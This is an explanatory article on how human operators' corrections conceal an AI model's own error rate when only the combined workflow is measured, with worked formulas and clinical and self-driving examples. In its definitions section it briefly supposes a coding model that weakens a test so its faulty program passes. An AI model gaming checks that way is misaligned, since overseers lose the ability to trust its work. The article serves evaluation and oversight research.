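# How human operators hide model flaws when only the combined workflow is evaluated

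## Why a good workflow result can come from a flawed model

Organisations rarely use an AI model's output untouched. A radiologist reads the scan alongside the model, an engineer reviews the code, or a moderator rules on the doubtful posts, and the organisation then measures the final result. That result can be good even when the model is poor, because these people correct its mistakes. They can also turn a good model's output into a poor result by overruling it when it is right. An evaluator who sees only the final result therefore cannot tell how much the model contributed. The problem is older than today's AI, and one of the clearest measurements of it comes from medical dictation.

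*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 clinical notes that physicians at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist edited the draft, and the physician reviewed and signed the edited version. The researchers compared every version with their own transcription of the audio. The software's drafts contained 8,161 errors in about 110,000 words, or 7.4 errors per 100 words. The rate fell to 0.4 after the transcriptionist's review and 0.3 in the signed notes.

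Many of these errors were trivial, but one draft had the heart drug verapamil where the physician had said Rapamune, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection. Zhou and colleagues called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note. By that standard, 138 of the 217 drafts had at least one significant error, compared with 17 of the signed notes.

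This 2018 result is about older software, but it is useful because the researchers measured every stage. *MedASR* (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates between 4.6% and 8.7%, depending on the medical specialty, for a dictation model from Google, and between 10.0% and 21.3% for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same recordings. These figures do not show a trend, because the recordings and scoring rules differ from those of Zhou and colleagues. In the 2018 study, the researchers could see the transcriptionist's version while making their reference transcription, which may have made the transcriptionists look slightly more accurate than they were. In a check on 33 notes, each of two annotators also missed about a fifth of the errors that the other had marked. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the fall from 7.4% to 0.4%.

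### The terms

The *workflow* here is the whole chain from recording to signed note. It includes the model and the people, tools and procedures that turn its output into a decision or product. It is wider than an AI system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as one or more models combined with components such as a chat interface, without mentioning people. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) distinguishes three basic forms of workflow. A person may decide with the model's help, a rule such as a vote may combine the person's answer with the model's, or the organisation may assign each case to one or the other. Online content moderation often takes the third form. A model handles the obvious violations and people rule on the ambiguous ones, so some of the model's output takes effect without anyone looking at it.

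An *operator* is any person who prompts, reviews, edits, approves or overrides the model's output in the workflow. The transcriptionist and the signing physician were both operators. The *model alone* is the model run on the same task with no person correcting, selecting or steering its output. In the dictation study, that output is the raw draft. Most deployments produce no measurement of the model alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* that an organisation that has deployed a workflow observes only the joint result, and must run tasks again with the model alone or the human alone to learn how either would have done. Zhou and colleagues could make the comparison because the hospitals had kept the raw drafts. If the hospitals had kept only the signed notes, nearly all of the transcriptionists' work would have been *unrecorded corrections*, which are repairs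 by an operator that appear in no evaluation record.

The *unit of analysis* is the thing a measurement or safety claim is about, such as the model, the human-model pair or the whole organisation. The 7.4% describes the software alone, while the 0.3% describes the software plus two layers of staff, so it is misleading to quote the 0.3% as a fact about the software. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) uses an even wider unit, the pathway by which an output enters and influences clinical care, because a wrong output may do no harm if somebody notices it, while a correct one may do harm, for instance by sending specialists more referrals than they can handle.

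A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated system is acceptably safe for a stated use, so it matters a great deal whether that system is the model or the whole workflow. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes an established definition from safety engineering, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Dictation software has a different operating environment when a transcriptionist checks its output than when no one does, so evidence from one setting does not by itself show that the software is safe in the other. This applies whichever side one takes in the dispute over whether to certify the model or the workflow.

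Operators also don't behave the same way every day. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recounts that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012 to measure it by counting how often people change a correct judgment to match a wrong output. Zhou and colleagues did not measure automation bias, but they found signs of cursory review. Transcriptionists mark unintelligible words with a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the 217 signed notes still had such blanks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant. Haste and misplaced trust would explain this equally well.

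Finally, *misalignment* means that a model pursues or does something its developers and users did not intend, as distinct from making a mistake. Software that turns "groin mass" into "grown mass", an error that remained in one signed note, has made a mistake. A coding model that weakened a test so that its own faulty program would pass would be misaligned. But an engineer who restored the test and repaired the program might record nothing, or record both repairs as bug fixes, and the finished product would look the same as if the model had only made a mistake.

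### Three patterns

Operators can hide a model's flaws by improving the workflow's result, as the transcriptionists did, but they can also hide its strengths by making the result worse. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI assistance did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone, so anyone who judged the models by the assisted results would have underrated them.

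Operators can also correct some of a model's errors while introducing others, so that the average error rate barely moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 100 of them wrong. Radiologists correct 60 of those errors but also overrule the model on 54 X-rays that it had read correctly, which leaves 40 + 54 = 94 errors. They have changed the result for 114 X-rays and introduced more than half of the remaining errors. But the workflow's error rate is 9.4% against the model's 10%, and someone comparing only those two rates would conclude that the radiologists made almost no difference. The value of their review depends on the kinds of errors they removed and added. If the 60 corrected errors were missed tumours and the 54 new ones were false alarms, the review was probably very valuable. If it was the other way round, the review did harm while slightly improving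 the average.

Even in the dictation study, transcriptionists introduced some errors while editing. Zhou and colleagues needed a category for their spelling mistakes, such as "hom" for "him". The fall in the error rate from 7.4% to 0.4% is therefore a net figure, and the transcriptionists must have repaired somewhat more of the software's errors than the difference suggests.

### Who draws the wrong conclusion

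The two institutions in the dictation study used the same product. Institution A's drafts had more errors than institution B's (7.6% against 6.6%), though that difference could be chance (P = .10). A's signed notes had fewer errors (0.2% against 0.6%, P = .003). If the hospitals had used rival products, a buyer comparing finished notes would have chosen A's because of work that A's staff had done. Part of the gap in signed notes may come from the kinds of notes sampled, since only one institution supplied office notes, which ended up with fewer errors than the rest. But the mix of notes is not a property of the software either, so the buyer's inference would still be unjustified.

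A manager might make a different mistake and cut the transcriptionists to save money, because with only 0.3% of words wrong in the signed notes, two rounds of checking seem unnecessary. But the transcriptionists had removed about 94% of the errors, whereas the physicians' review removed a net 29% or so of those that remained. Without the transcriptionists, a physician would open a note with 37.6 errors on average instead of 2.1. If physicians removed the same 29% of errors from the raw drafts, the signed notes would have more than 5 errors per 100 words. They might remove a larger share because the errors would be so conspicuous, or a smaller share because there would be so many; the study did not test this. Zhou and colleagues warn that moving the editing from transcriptionists to clinicians may increase errors if clinicians cannot review their notes adequately, and the 16 notes with unfilled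 blanks suggest that some already could not.

A model's developer often sees only usage data, not the patient or the final outcome. One example is the share of AI-drafted text that physicians edited, which a vendor reported in the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. A low share can mean that the drafts were good or that physicians signed them without reading. A high share is about as hard to interpret, because people edit for reasons unrelated to error. In the dictation study, transcriptionists made stylistic changes to 180 of the 217 notes, and physicians added information to 59. A developer who treats acceptance as proof of correctness will count the "grown mass" note as a success.

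Regulators tend to have outcome statistics, which are an even less direct measure of the model. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians in 2024 could ask a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of the tool's responses. Clinicians did not act on 48 of these and adopted the other 67 wholly or in part, and follow-up found no adverse patient outcomes from any of them. Outcome data alone would therefore not have revealed the harmful recommendations. The 48 did no harm because clinicians did not follow the advice, but the lack of adverse outcomes from the 67 must have another explanation, perhaps that many of the problems were mild (the reviewers rated 78 of the 115 responses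 as minor concerns), or perhaps luck.

A later, larger randomised trial in the same network of clinics had the same limitation. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and found treatment failure within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. The difference was not significant after adjustment. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's responses to notes it had flagged as seriously wrong, and rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The researchers caution against reading the similar outcomes as evidence of equal safety, because the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

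Incident reports do not fill the gap. Sebin and Karaman Sebin observe that medical device reports do not include how many times the device was used, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them. They also observe that the reports rarely separate the AI's contribution from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* raises doubts about whether the US Food and Drug Administration's adverse-event database captures problems specific to AI. Clinicians who correct an error as they work also have little reason to report it.

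The buyer, the manager, the developer and the regulator all need an evaluator to break down the final error rate. For a given deployment, the evaluator measures how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors the operators fix, and how many errors they add. A short formula relates these quantities to the final error rate. The evaluator also checks whether any of the fixed errors point to misalignment, and can then judge whether a safety case depends on the model, on the people around it, or on a division of labour between them that could end with the next budget.

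## Separating the model's error rate from the operators' catch rate

Four rates describe a batch of cases in which the model's output and the final result are each either right or wrong. The *model error rate*, e, is the share of cases in which the model's output is wrong. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that operators notice and correct. The *introduced error rate*, h, is the share of correct outputs that operators turn into wrong results. The *workflow error rate*, W, is the share of cases in which the final result is wrong after all human work.

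If there are N cases, the model produces eN wrong outputs. Operators put right a share c of them, which leaves e(1 − c)N. The model also produces (1 − e)N correct outputs, and operators spoil a share h of those, which adds (1 − e)hN errors. A final result cannot be wrong in any other way, so adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

W = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

In the invented X-ray example, e was 10%, c was 60% and h was 6% (54 of the 900 correct readings). The formula gives 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 9.4%, as before. A mistake does not count as caught if the operator notices it but replaces it with a different mistake.

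Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the same equation for breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on a mammogram and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. They had considered a simpler description, in which the software and the reader search the film separately and a cancer is overlooked only if both miss it. This would be convenient if the two failed independently and an analyst could measure each alone, but they could not be sure that readers search and judge in the same way once they have the software's marks in front of them. The equation above avoids this problem because c and h describe operators who are already working with the model, so an analyst cannot measure c by testing the operators without it.

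Rearranging the formula as W = h + e(1 − c − h) shows that a better model cannot reduce W below h unless the operators also change, a limit that Strigini and colleagues stress. In the X-ray example, a perfect model would still leave 6% of results wrong, because radiologists would overrule it in those cases.

### One workflow error rate, many possible models

An evaluator who knows only the workflow's error rate, W, has one equation with three unknowns: the model's error rate, e, the operators' catch rate, c, and the rate at which operators spoil correct results. If W is 0.5%, the model could be perfect while operators spoil one result in 200, or it could always be wrong while operators repair 99.5% of its output. Assuming that operators introduce no errors doesn't help much, because e is then W/(1 − c), which can still be anything from 0.5% to 100%.

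Consider two models, both with h = 0:

| | e | c | W now | W if c falls 15 points | W without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 95% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10% |
| Model B | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.65% | 1% |

In 1,000 cases, A's operators correct 95 errors and B's correct 5, leaving 5 wrong results in each workflow. A buyer who compared only the results would have no reason to prefer either. But if the operators' catch rate fell by one percentage point, the workflow's error rate, W, would rise by 0.1 percentage points for A and 0.01 for B.

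An equal fall of 15 points is unfair to A because it quadruples the share of errors that A's operators miss, from 5% to 20%, while raising the share that B's miss only from 50% to 65%. We shouldn't assume that two teams' catch rates would fall by the same amount, but the last column doesn't depend on that assumption. Without review, errors rise twentyfold with A and only double with B.

### How little a clean record proves

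Some workflows have no known failures. For surgical complications that have not yet occurred, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule that also applies here. After n cases without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate W is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. This "rule of three" holds because the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − W)^n, which drops to 5% when W is roughly 3/n. A clean record of 3,000 cases therefore puts the upper bound on W near 0.1%.

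The bound on the model's error rate, e, is much looser. If c is 95% and h is zero, a W of 0.1% corresponds to an e of 2%. Such a model would make about 60 errors in 3,000 cases, and operators who catch 95% of errors would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 60. If c were 99%, the same clean record would be compatible with an e of 10%. If nobody knows c, the record puts no useful limit on e.

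An evaluator can get a far tighter bound by checking the model's output before operators touch it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the rule of three to these raw drafts. To show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate, e, is below q, an evaluator needs about 3/q drafts, all without errors. 150 clean drafts would therefore put e below 2%. The 3,000 final results could establish no tighter bound than that, even if the catch rate were known to be 95%.

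Both calculations require independent cases, but cases in real deployments often come in clusters. In Lijo's experiment, the 140 clean drafts came from only 20 sets of company filings, and he calls it generous to count them as independent. If nobody audits the finished results, unnoticed errors count as successes, and the true W may be well above the bound even if the record is clean.

### Opportunity and risk

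*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses closely related quantities to study whether people and models make different mistakes. It defines *opportunity* as the share of all cases in which the human is right and the model is wrong, and *risk* as the share of all cases in which the human is wrong and the model is right. It also defines two conditional accuracies, q₀ for how often the human is right when the model is wrong and q₁ for how often the human is right when the model is right.

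If the human answer always becomes the final result, q₀ plays the part of c, and q₁ that of 1 − h. Opportunity is then ec, risk is (1 − e)h, and the formula becomes

W = e − opportunity + risk

In the X-ray example, opportunity was 6% and risk was 5.4%. Human involvement lowers the error rate only when opportunity exceeds risk. Shi and colleagues also consider an ideal selector that picks the right answer whenever either party has one. Its error rate is lower than that of the better party by the smaller of opportunity and risk. For the X-rays that is 5.4 points, which would bring the error rate down from 9.4% to 4%, the share of cases in which the model and the radiologist are both wrong.

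The same arithmetic applies to review, but the measurements may not carry over. The raters in this study answered the items themselves rather than only reviewing the model's output. For unassisted raters, q₀ measures whether a committee of three can answer a question that the model got wrong. A reviewer sees a specific wrong answer, which may make the job easier, since checking a citation takes less knowledge than finding one, or harder, if the answer is persuasive.

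Some of the assisted raters came closer to reviewing. One method gave them three candidate answers to choose from, and another split the task into parts and filled in many of the answers for them to edit (96% of the parts in one dataset). But the researchers calculated q₀ against the answer the model gave on its own, which was not necessarily the suggestion the rater saw. An evaluator should not use q₀ from such an experiment as the catch rate of a deployed workflow.

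### Where an average catch rate misleads

The formula is true by definition for the batch of cases that supplied its numbers. But predictions for another batch can be wrong if they reuse the same c, because c is an average over different kinds of error.

Suppose a model drafts 10,000 clinic letters and makes 900 conspicuous errors, such as garbled sentences, and 100 plausible ones, such as a wrong but believable dose. Each faulty letter has one error, and operators introduce none of their own. They catch 98% of the conspicuous errors and 20% of the plausible ones, so 98 letters (18 + 80) go out with an error. The overall catch rate for the two kinds of error is 90.2%.

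The developer then releases a version that makes only 100 conspicuous errors and the same 100 plausible ones. The model error rate has fallen from 10% to 2%. There are 82 wrong letters, rather than the roughly 20 a manager would expect from the old catch rate, because the update removed errors that operators were already catching. Someone who recalculated the catch rate would find that it had dropped to 59% and might blame the operators, even though they are working exactly as they did before.

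The remedy is to apply the formula to each class of case separately, then average the results, weighted by how common each class is. Strigini and colleagues do this in an invented screening example, where 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. Readers and software together miss 18.9% of the cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers lowers that only to 18.7%, because readers do nearly as well on those cases when the software fails. Making the same improvement on difficult cancers instead lowers it to 17.1%, because readers depend much more on the software there.

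Evidence is mixed on whether operators are worst at seeing the most severe errors, which would be especially worrying. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked 12 experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts flagged 29% of the ratings that were two points off on a five-point scale, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Bigger errors were easier to notice, but the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. For example, writing verapamil for Rapamune could give a patient the wrong drug, yet it changes only one word and leaves the sentence fluent.

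*For the record*, a review of voice documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The automated checkers that Fox and colleagues tested did much worse on omissions. They scored eight checker designs on telling flawed clinical notes from the same notes without the flaw, where 0.5 is chance. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. A workflow that relies on such a checker could have a high average catch rate and still let most omissions through.

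Operators and models can also get the same cases wrong. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), formal work on human-AI teams commonly assumes that human and model errors are independent once the true answer is known. In its simplest form, this assumption implies that people are as accurate on the cases the model gets wrong as on any others. But in Shi and colleagues' data, unassisted committees answered 62.5% of all items correctly and only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong.

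A small audit of emergency discharge notes points the same way. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes for the same cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were not very important. That may be right, but physicians who would have left an item out themselves are also unlikely to notice its absence from a draft. The audit also found one fabrication, a record of procedures nobody had performed, which five of the six physicians removed.

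For the same reason, a second reviewer usually catches fewer of the remaining errors than you would expect if the two reviewers' misses were independent. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested that kind of calculation on forecasters. Among the most accurate tenth, three forecasters would all have been wrong on 0.15% of questions if their errors were independent, but they were all wrong on 2.95%. Forecasting is a different task from checking, but reviewers with the same training and the same draft have many reasons to miss the same errors.

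### The catch rate changes with the work

Operators with too many outputs to check, or too little evidence to check them against, will catch fewer errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this general point about oversight and cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Two models with almost the same e can therefore require very different amounts of review, and a team that can keep up with one may fall behind with the other.

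A better model may lower the catch rate too, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, a larger share than when such cells were more common. Taking the majority vote of several students made the result slightly worse, because most of them were already wrong. The students were not reviewing a model's output, so it is only a reasonable guess that operators respond to rare model errors in the same way.

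Lijo derives an extreme version of this from a mathematical model of checking. An operator searches each output for an error, and the longer the operator searches without finding one, the less likely an error becomes. The operator stops when another minute of searching is likely to save less than a minute of later work. The share of outputs that still contain an error at that point depends on the stakes and on how quickly the operator finds errors, but not on e. With Lijo's illustrative figures (an average of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escapes), it is about 0.85%. As long as the model is wrong more often than that, W stays at 0.85% and improving the model only saves checking time.

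Models A and B fit this pattern. An operator who lets through errors in 0.5% of either model's outputs would catch 95% of A's errors and 50% of B's, and would spend about four times as long checking each of A's outputs as each of B's. An evaluator who measures checking time could therefore notice a difference between the models that doesn't show up in W.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows how often the model is wrong. Lijo also tested what happens when the operator is wrong about this rate, using an AI reviewer in place of a person. He told it that 3% of a set of financial briefs contained an error, when 30% did. It checked far fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. It missed errors only in briefs where it had not looked up the figures that would have exposed them.

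## Recording the corrections operators make

Calculating a catch rate requires a record of what the operators corrected, but people seldom report the problems they fix while working.

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 166 were obstacles such as missing medication, broken equipment or an ordinary meal sent to a diabetic patient. In 93% of those cases, the nurse found a way to continue the patient's care but didn't tell anyone about the obstacle or look into its cause. One nurse who ran out of clean linen, for example, fetched some from another unit. The researchers had picked eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

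Lack of time is a better explanation, since the nurses were losing 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift to such failures. Many also took pride in coping, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. One nurse said that to get a manager's attention, a problem had to be "something you can't solve on your own". An operator can correct a wrong dose in a model's draft in seconds, so it would not meet that standard.

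The study is weaker evidence about mistakes in other people's work. Only 28 of the 194 failures were errors rather than obstacles, and other people had made about five of those. Reporting a model's error gets no colleague into trouble, so operators may be more willing to do it. But reporting still takes time, and fixing the error is enough to finish the operator's own task.

Operators can also contribute a great deal without correcting anything. Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool that went live at Duke University's hospital in 2018, scores emergency patients every hour for their risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the scores and calls the emergency physician about high-risk patients, and the physician decides whether to treat. Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that these nurses did most of the work of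 fitting the tool into the hospital, and that much of this work was hidden and undervalued. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses learned the physicians' schedules and gauged their moods by asking how they were. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) adds that the nurses waited for a quiet time of day to discuss several patients in one call.

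The nurses also began to read each patient's chart before calling, which nobody had designed as a step and which they did outside the app. Only about one in five of the model's high-risk alerts was correct, so the physician had good reason to want more than a score. Royer (2020), in a summary also titled *Repairing Innovation*, recounts that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care had improved because the calls kept physicians thinking about sepsis, rather than because of the alerts. Nobody can tell which from the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, because the nurses' work came between the two.

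### What to log

Operators can make up for a model's weaknesses in at least five ways, and each requires a different record.

| What the operator does | Example | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the output | A clinician changes a dose in a drafted note, or an engineer changes generated code before merging it | The untouched output and the final version |
| Re-prompts the model or steers its input | A user asks again until the answer is acceptable | Every prompt and every output, including rejected ones |
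| Discards the output | A nurse deletes an AI-drafted reply to a patient and writes a new one | Every output, marked as used, partly used or unused |
| Chooses which cases the model sees | A physician uses the tool only for simple visits | All eligible cases, including those the model never received |
| Does the task by hand | A clinician stops using the tool for one section of the note | The handmade result and the reason for it |

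Comparing drafts with finished work does not reveal most of these corrections. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Some clinicians used it only for the sections they considered reliable. Many had also changed how they spoke. When a patient pointed to a rash, they would say aloud which arm it was on, and some narrated their physical examinations or summarised the visit at the end so that the tool would pick up the details. This improved the drafts, so even an unedited draft partly reflects the clinician's work.

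Several of the clinicians also wanted to be able to re-prompt the scribe. If a vendor adds that feature but stores only the last draft, a bad draft followed by a good one will look like a success that needed no editing.

Operators' choices about which cases to use the model for can be just as hard to see. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians at another University of California health system could use a scribe whenever they liked for two months. One produced 10 notes with it and another 809. Without a list of all their visits, an evaluator cannot tell whether the light users were busy elsewhere, disliked the tool or used it only for easy patients.

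### Comparing drafts with final versions

Editing is the easiest form of correction to study if someone has kept the drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, studied edits to notes from two commercial scribes. They sampled 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Each note had at least one AI-drafted section that a clinician had edited, which gave them 314 pairs of sections to compare.

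A program first compared each pair word by word. If a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day), the program would mark "500 mg" as a replacement for "one pump". It found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements across all the pairs.

Single words are hard to interpret out of context, so the researchers widened each change to the sentence or sentences that contained it and treated adjacent or overlapping changes as one edit. When a clinician had split a sentence or merged several, the researchers matched the whole group of sentences before the change to the whole group after it. This produced 713 edits.

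Two researchers then read edits from about 70 notes, until they stopped finding new kinds, and drew up a list of codes. The final list had 11 codes, including medication, diagnosis, abbreviation and degree of certainty. Eight coders, who didn't know which vendor's scribe had written the draft, gave each edit every code that applied. The Keppra edit would count as medication. Agreement between coders was moderate (a kappa of 0.568, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), and they settled their differences by discussion.

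Of the 713 edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses, with some edits falling into more than one category. Changes to terminology and tone were much less common. Only 4.1% of edits changed how certain a statement sounded, for instance from "due to" to "likely due to".

The 40.0% for tests and orders is a share of edits, not the scribes' error rate. The sample contained only edited notes, so it shows what kinds of changes clinicians make but not how often they make them. The researchers also worked without the recordings and did not check whether the drafts were wrong or the edits right. An evaluator who wants error rates should sample from all the drafts, including unedited and unused ones, and keep the audio.

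### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure of error

Vendors can calculate the amount of editing automatically, but it is a poor substitute for an error rate because it seems to depend on the physician as well as the draft. In the 31-physician pilot, the vendor divided the number of words a physician had added, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final note. The median was 9.0% across the 960 notes with data, and physicians left 14.9% of those notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, although they all used the same product. Some surely had harder visits to document, but differences in draft quality are unlikely to explain all of that 36-fold range.

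The same physicians rated 356 drafts for errors, usually within hours of the visit. In 18% they found omissions, in 11.5% invented information, and in 9.3% real information that the scribe had misattributed or included by accident. In 5.3% they found an error that they thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

These ratings did not track the amount of editing. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, compared with 8.3% for family physicians, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. The group had only three specialists, and the editing figure comes from 21 notes that may not be among the 26. Still, if the amount of editing were a good measure of error, it should not be highest among the users who reported no errors.

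The measure also counts all words equally. One draft contained a mistaken instruction to start aspirin, which the physician rated 4 out of 5 for potential harm. Deleting that instruction would change perhaps 1% of the words in a 450-word note, while turning the note into bullet points might change a third of them.

Changes in how much operators edit may be more useful to track than the amount at any one time. The pilot's researchers suggest watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as a sign that physicians have become more or less vigilant. Someone would still have to check a sample of notes to rule out a change in the scribe.

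The physicians' ratings are also not a full count of errors, because physicians can report only the errors they notice. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by playing recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five scribes and grading the unedited notes against a prepared list of key facts. On average, 26.3% of the facts were wrong or missing, ranging from 16.7% for the best scribe to 46.1% for the worst, which was free. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions. The error rates are shares of facts rather than of notes, so they are not comparable with the pilot's figures.

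### Sorting edits into error, preference and new information

In the Irvine interviews, Guo and colleagues asked 30 clinicians why they edited. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, but more mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to review (26) and billing, legal or evidentiary requirements (25). These are counts of clinicians rather than edits, so they do not show what share of the edits corrected errors.

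Most edits add new information, correct an error or reflect a preference. An edit adds *new information* if the model had no access to what the operator added or changed. For example, some oncology notes need details of consent for billing that clinicians would not naturally mention to the patient. An edit corrects an *error* if the model had access to the information but its draft was false, misleading or missing something the note required, as when clinicians found that a scribe had attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Any other edit is a *preference*, such as changing "she's doing okay" to "patient reports stable condition".

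Without the recording or the operator's explanation, it can be hard to tell whether an edit corrects an error or reflects a preference. One clinician complained that the scribe had written a diagnosis as definite when they had said "possibly". Restoring the doubt corrects an error. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection, which is a preference. A word-by-word comparison would show much the same change in both cases.

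Gestures also make edits hard to classify. If a patient silently points to a sore wrist and the clinician later adds "left wrist", the clinician is supplying new information, because a scribe that only listens could not have captured it. The model made no mistake, but the workflow will miss this kind of detail every time a patient points. New information that a better set-up could have captured is worth counting separately.

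The sorter should also check whether each edit was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators edit 120 of 1,000 drafts: 50 edits correct an error, 40 are preferences, 25 add new information and 5 introduce an error into a correct draft. The share of drafts with edits is 12%, and the share with corrected errors is 5%. Neither is the model error rate, because the log doesn't record errors that operators missed. If checking all the drafts against the recordings reveals 30 such errors, the model error rate is 8%. The catch rate is 50 of 80 errors, or 62.5%, and the introduced error rate is 5 of 920 correct drafts, or about 0.5%. Counting all edits would overstate the model's errors by half, and counting only corrections would understate them by more than a third.

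Operators may not have time for all this. The pilot's rating form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but the median physician rated 11, despite regular reminders. It is more realistic to store every draft automatically and ask operators to give reasons for only a small sample.

### Disengagements in self-driving cars

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each *disengagement*, when the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) summarises reports covering more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

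The number of disengagements per mile depends on the driver and the road as well as the car, so it isn't an error rate for the car alone. A nervous driver, or one whose employer insists on caution, will take over more often in the same car. A company can lower its rate by testing on quiet streets. California's Department of Motor Vehicles warns that the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. Companies also don't have to report disengagements once they operate under a deployment permit rather than a testing one. The reports exclude systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, too. A human driver must supervise those systems all the time, so the reports contain no interventions from the cars that rely on people most.

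The department has now replaced the measure, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cites overreporting of "routine, non-safety deactivations" as one reason. It adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, as CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* explains. The department's February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher.

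A sensor can detect hard braking without anyone deciding whether it matters, which removes one source of inconsistency. But it may not detect a driver taking over early and gently, so whether those takeovers are recorded will depend largely on what companies count as a system failure. If software working as designed misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver steers away in good time, a company might conclude that nothing failed, and the new rules would then miss a correction that the old ones caught.

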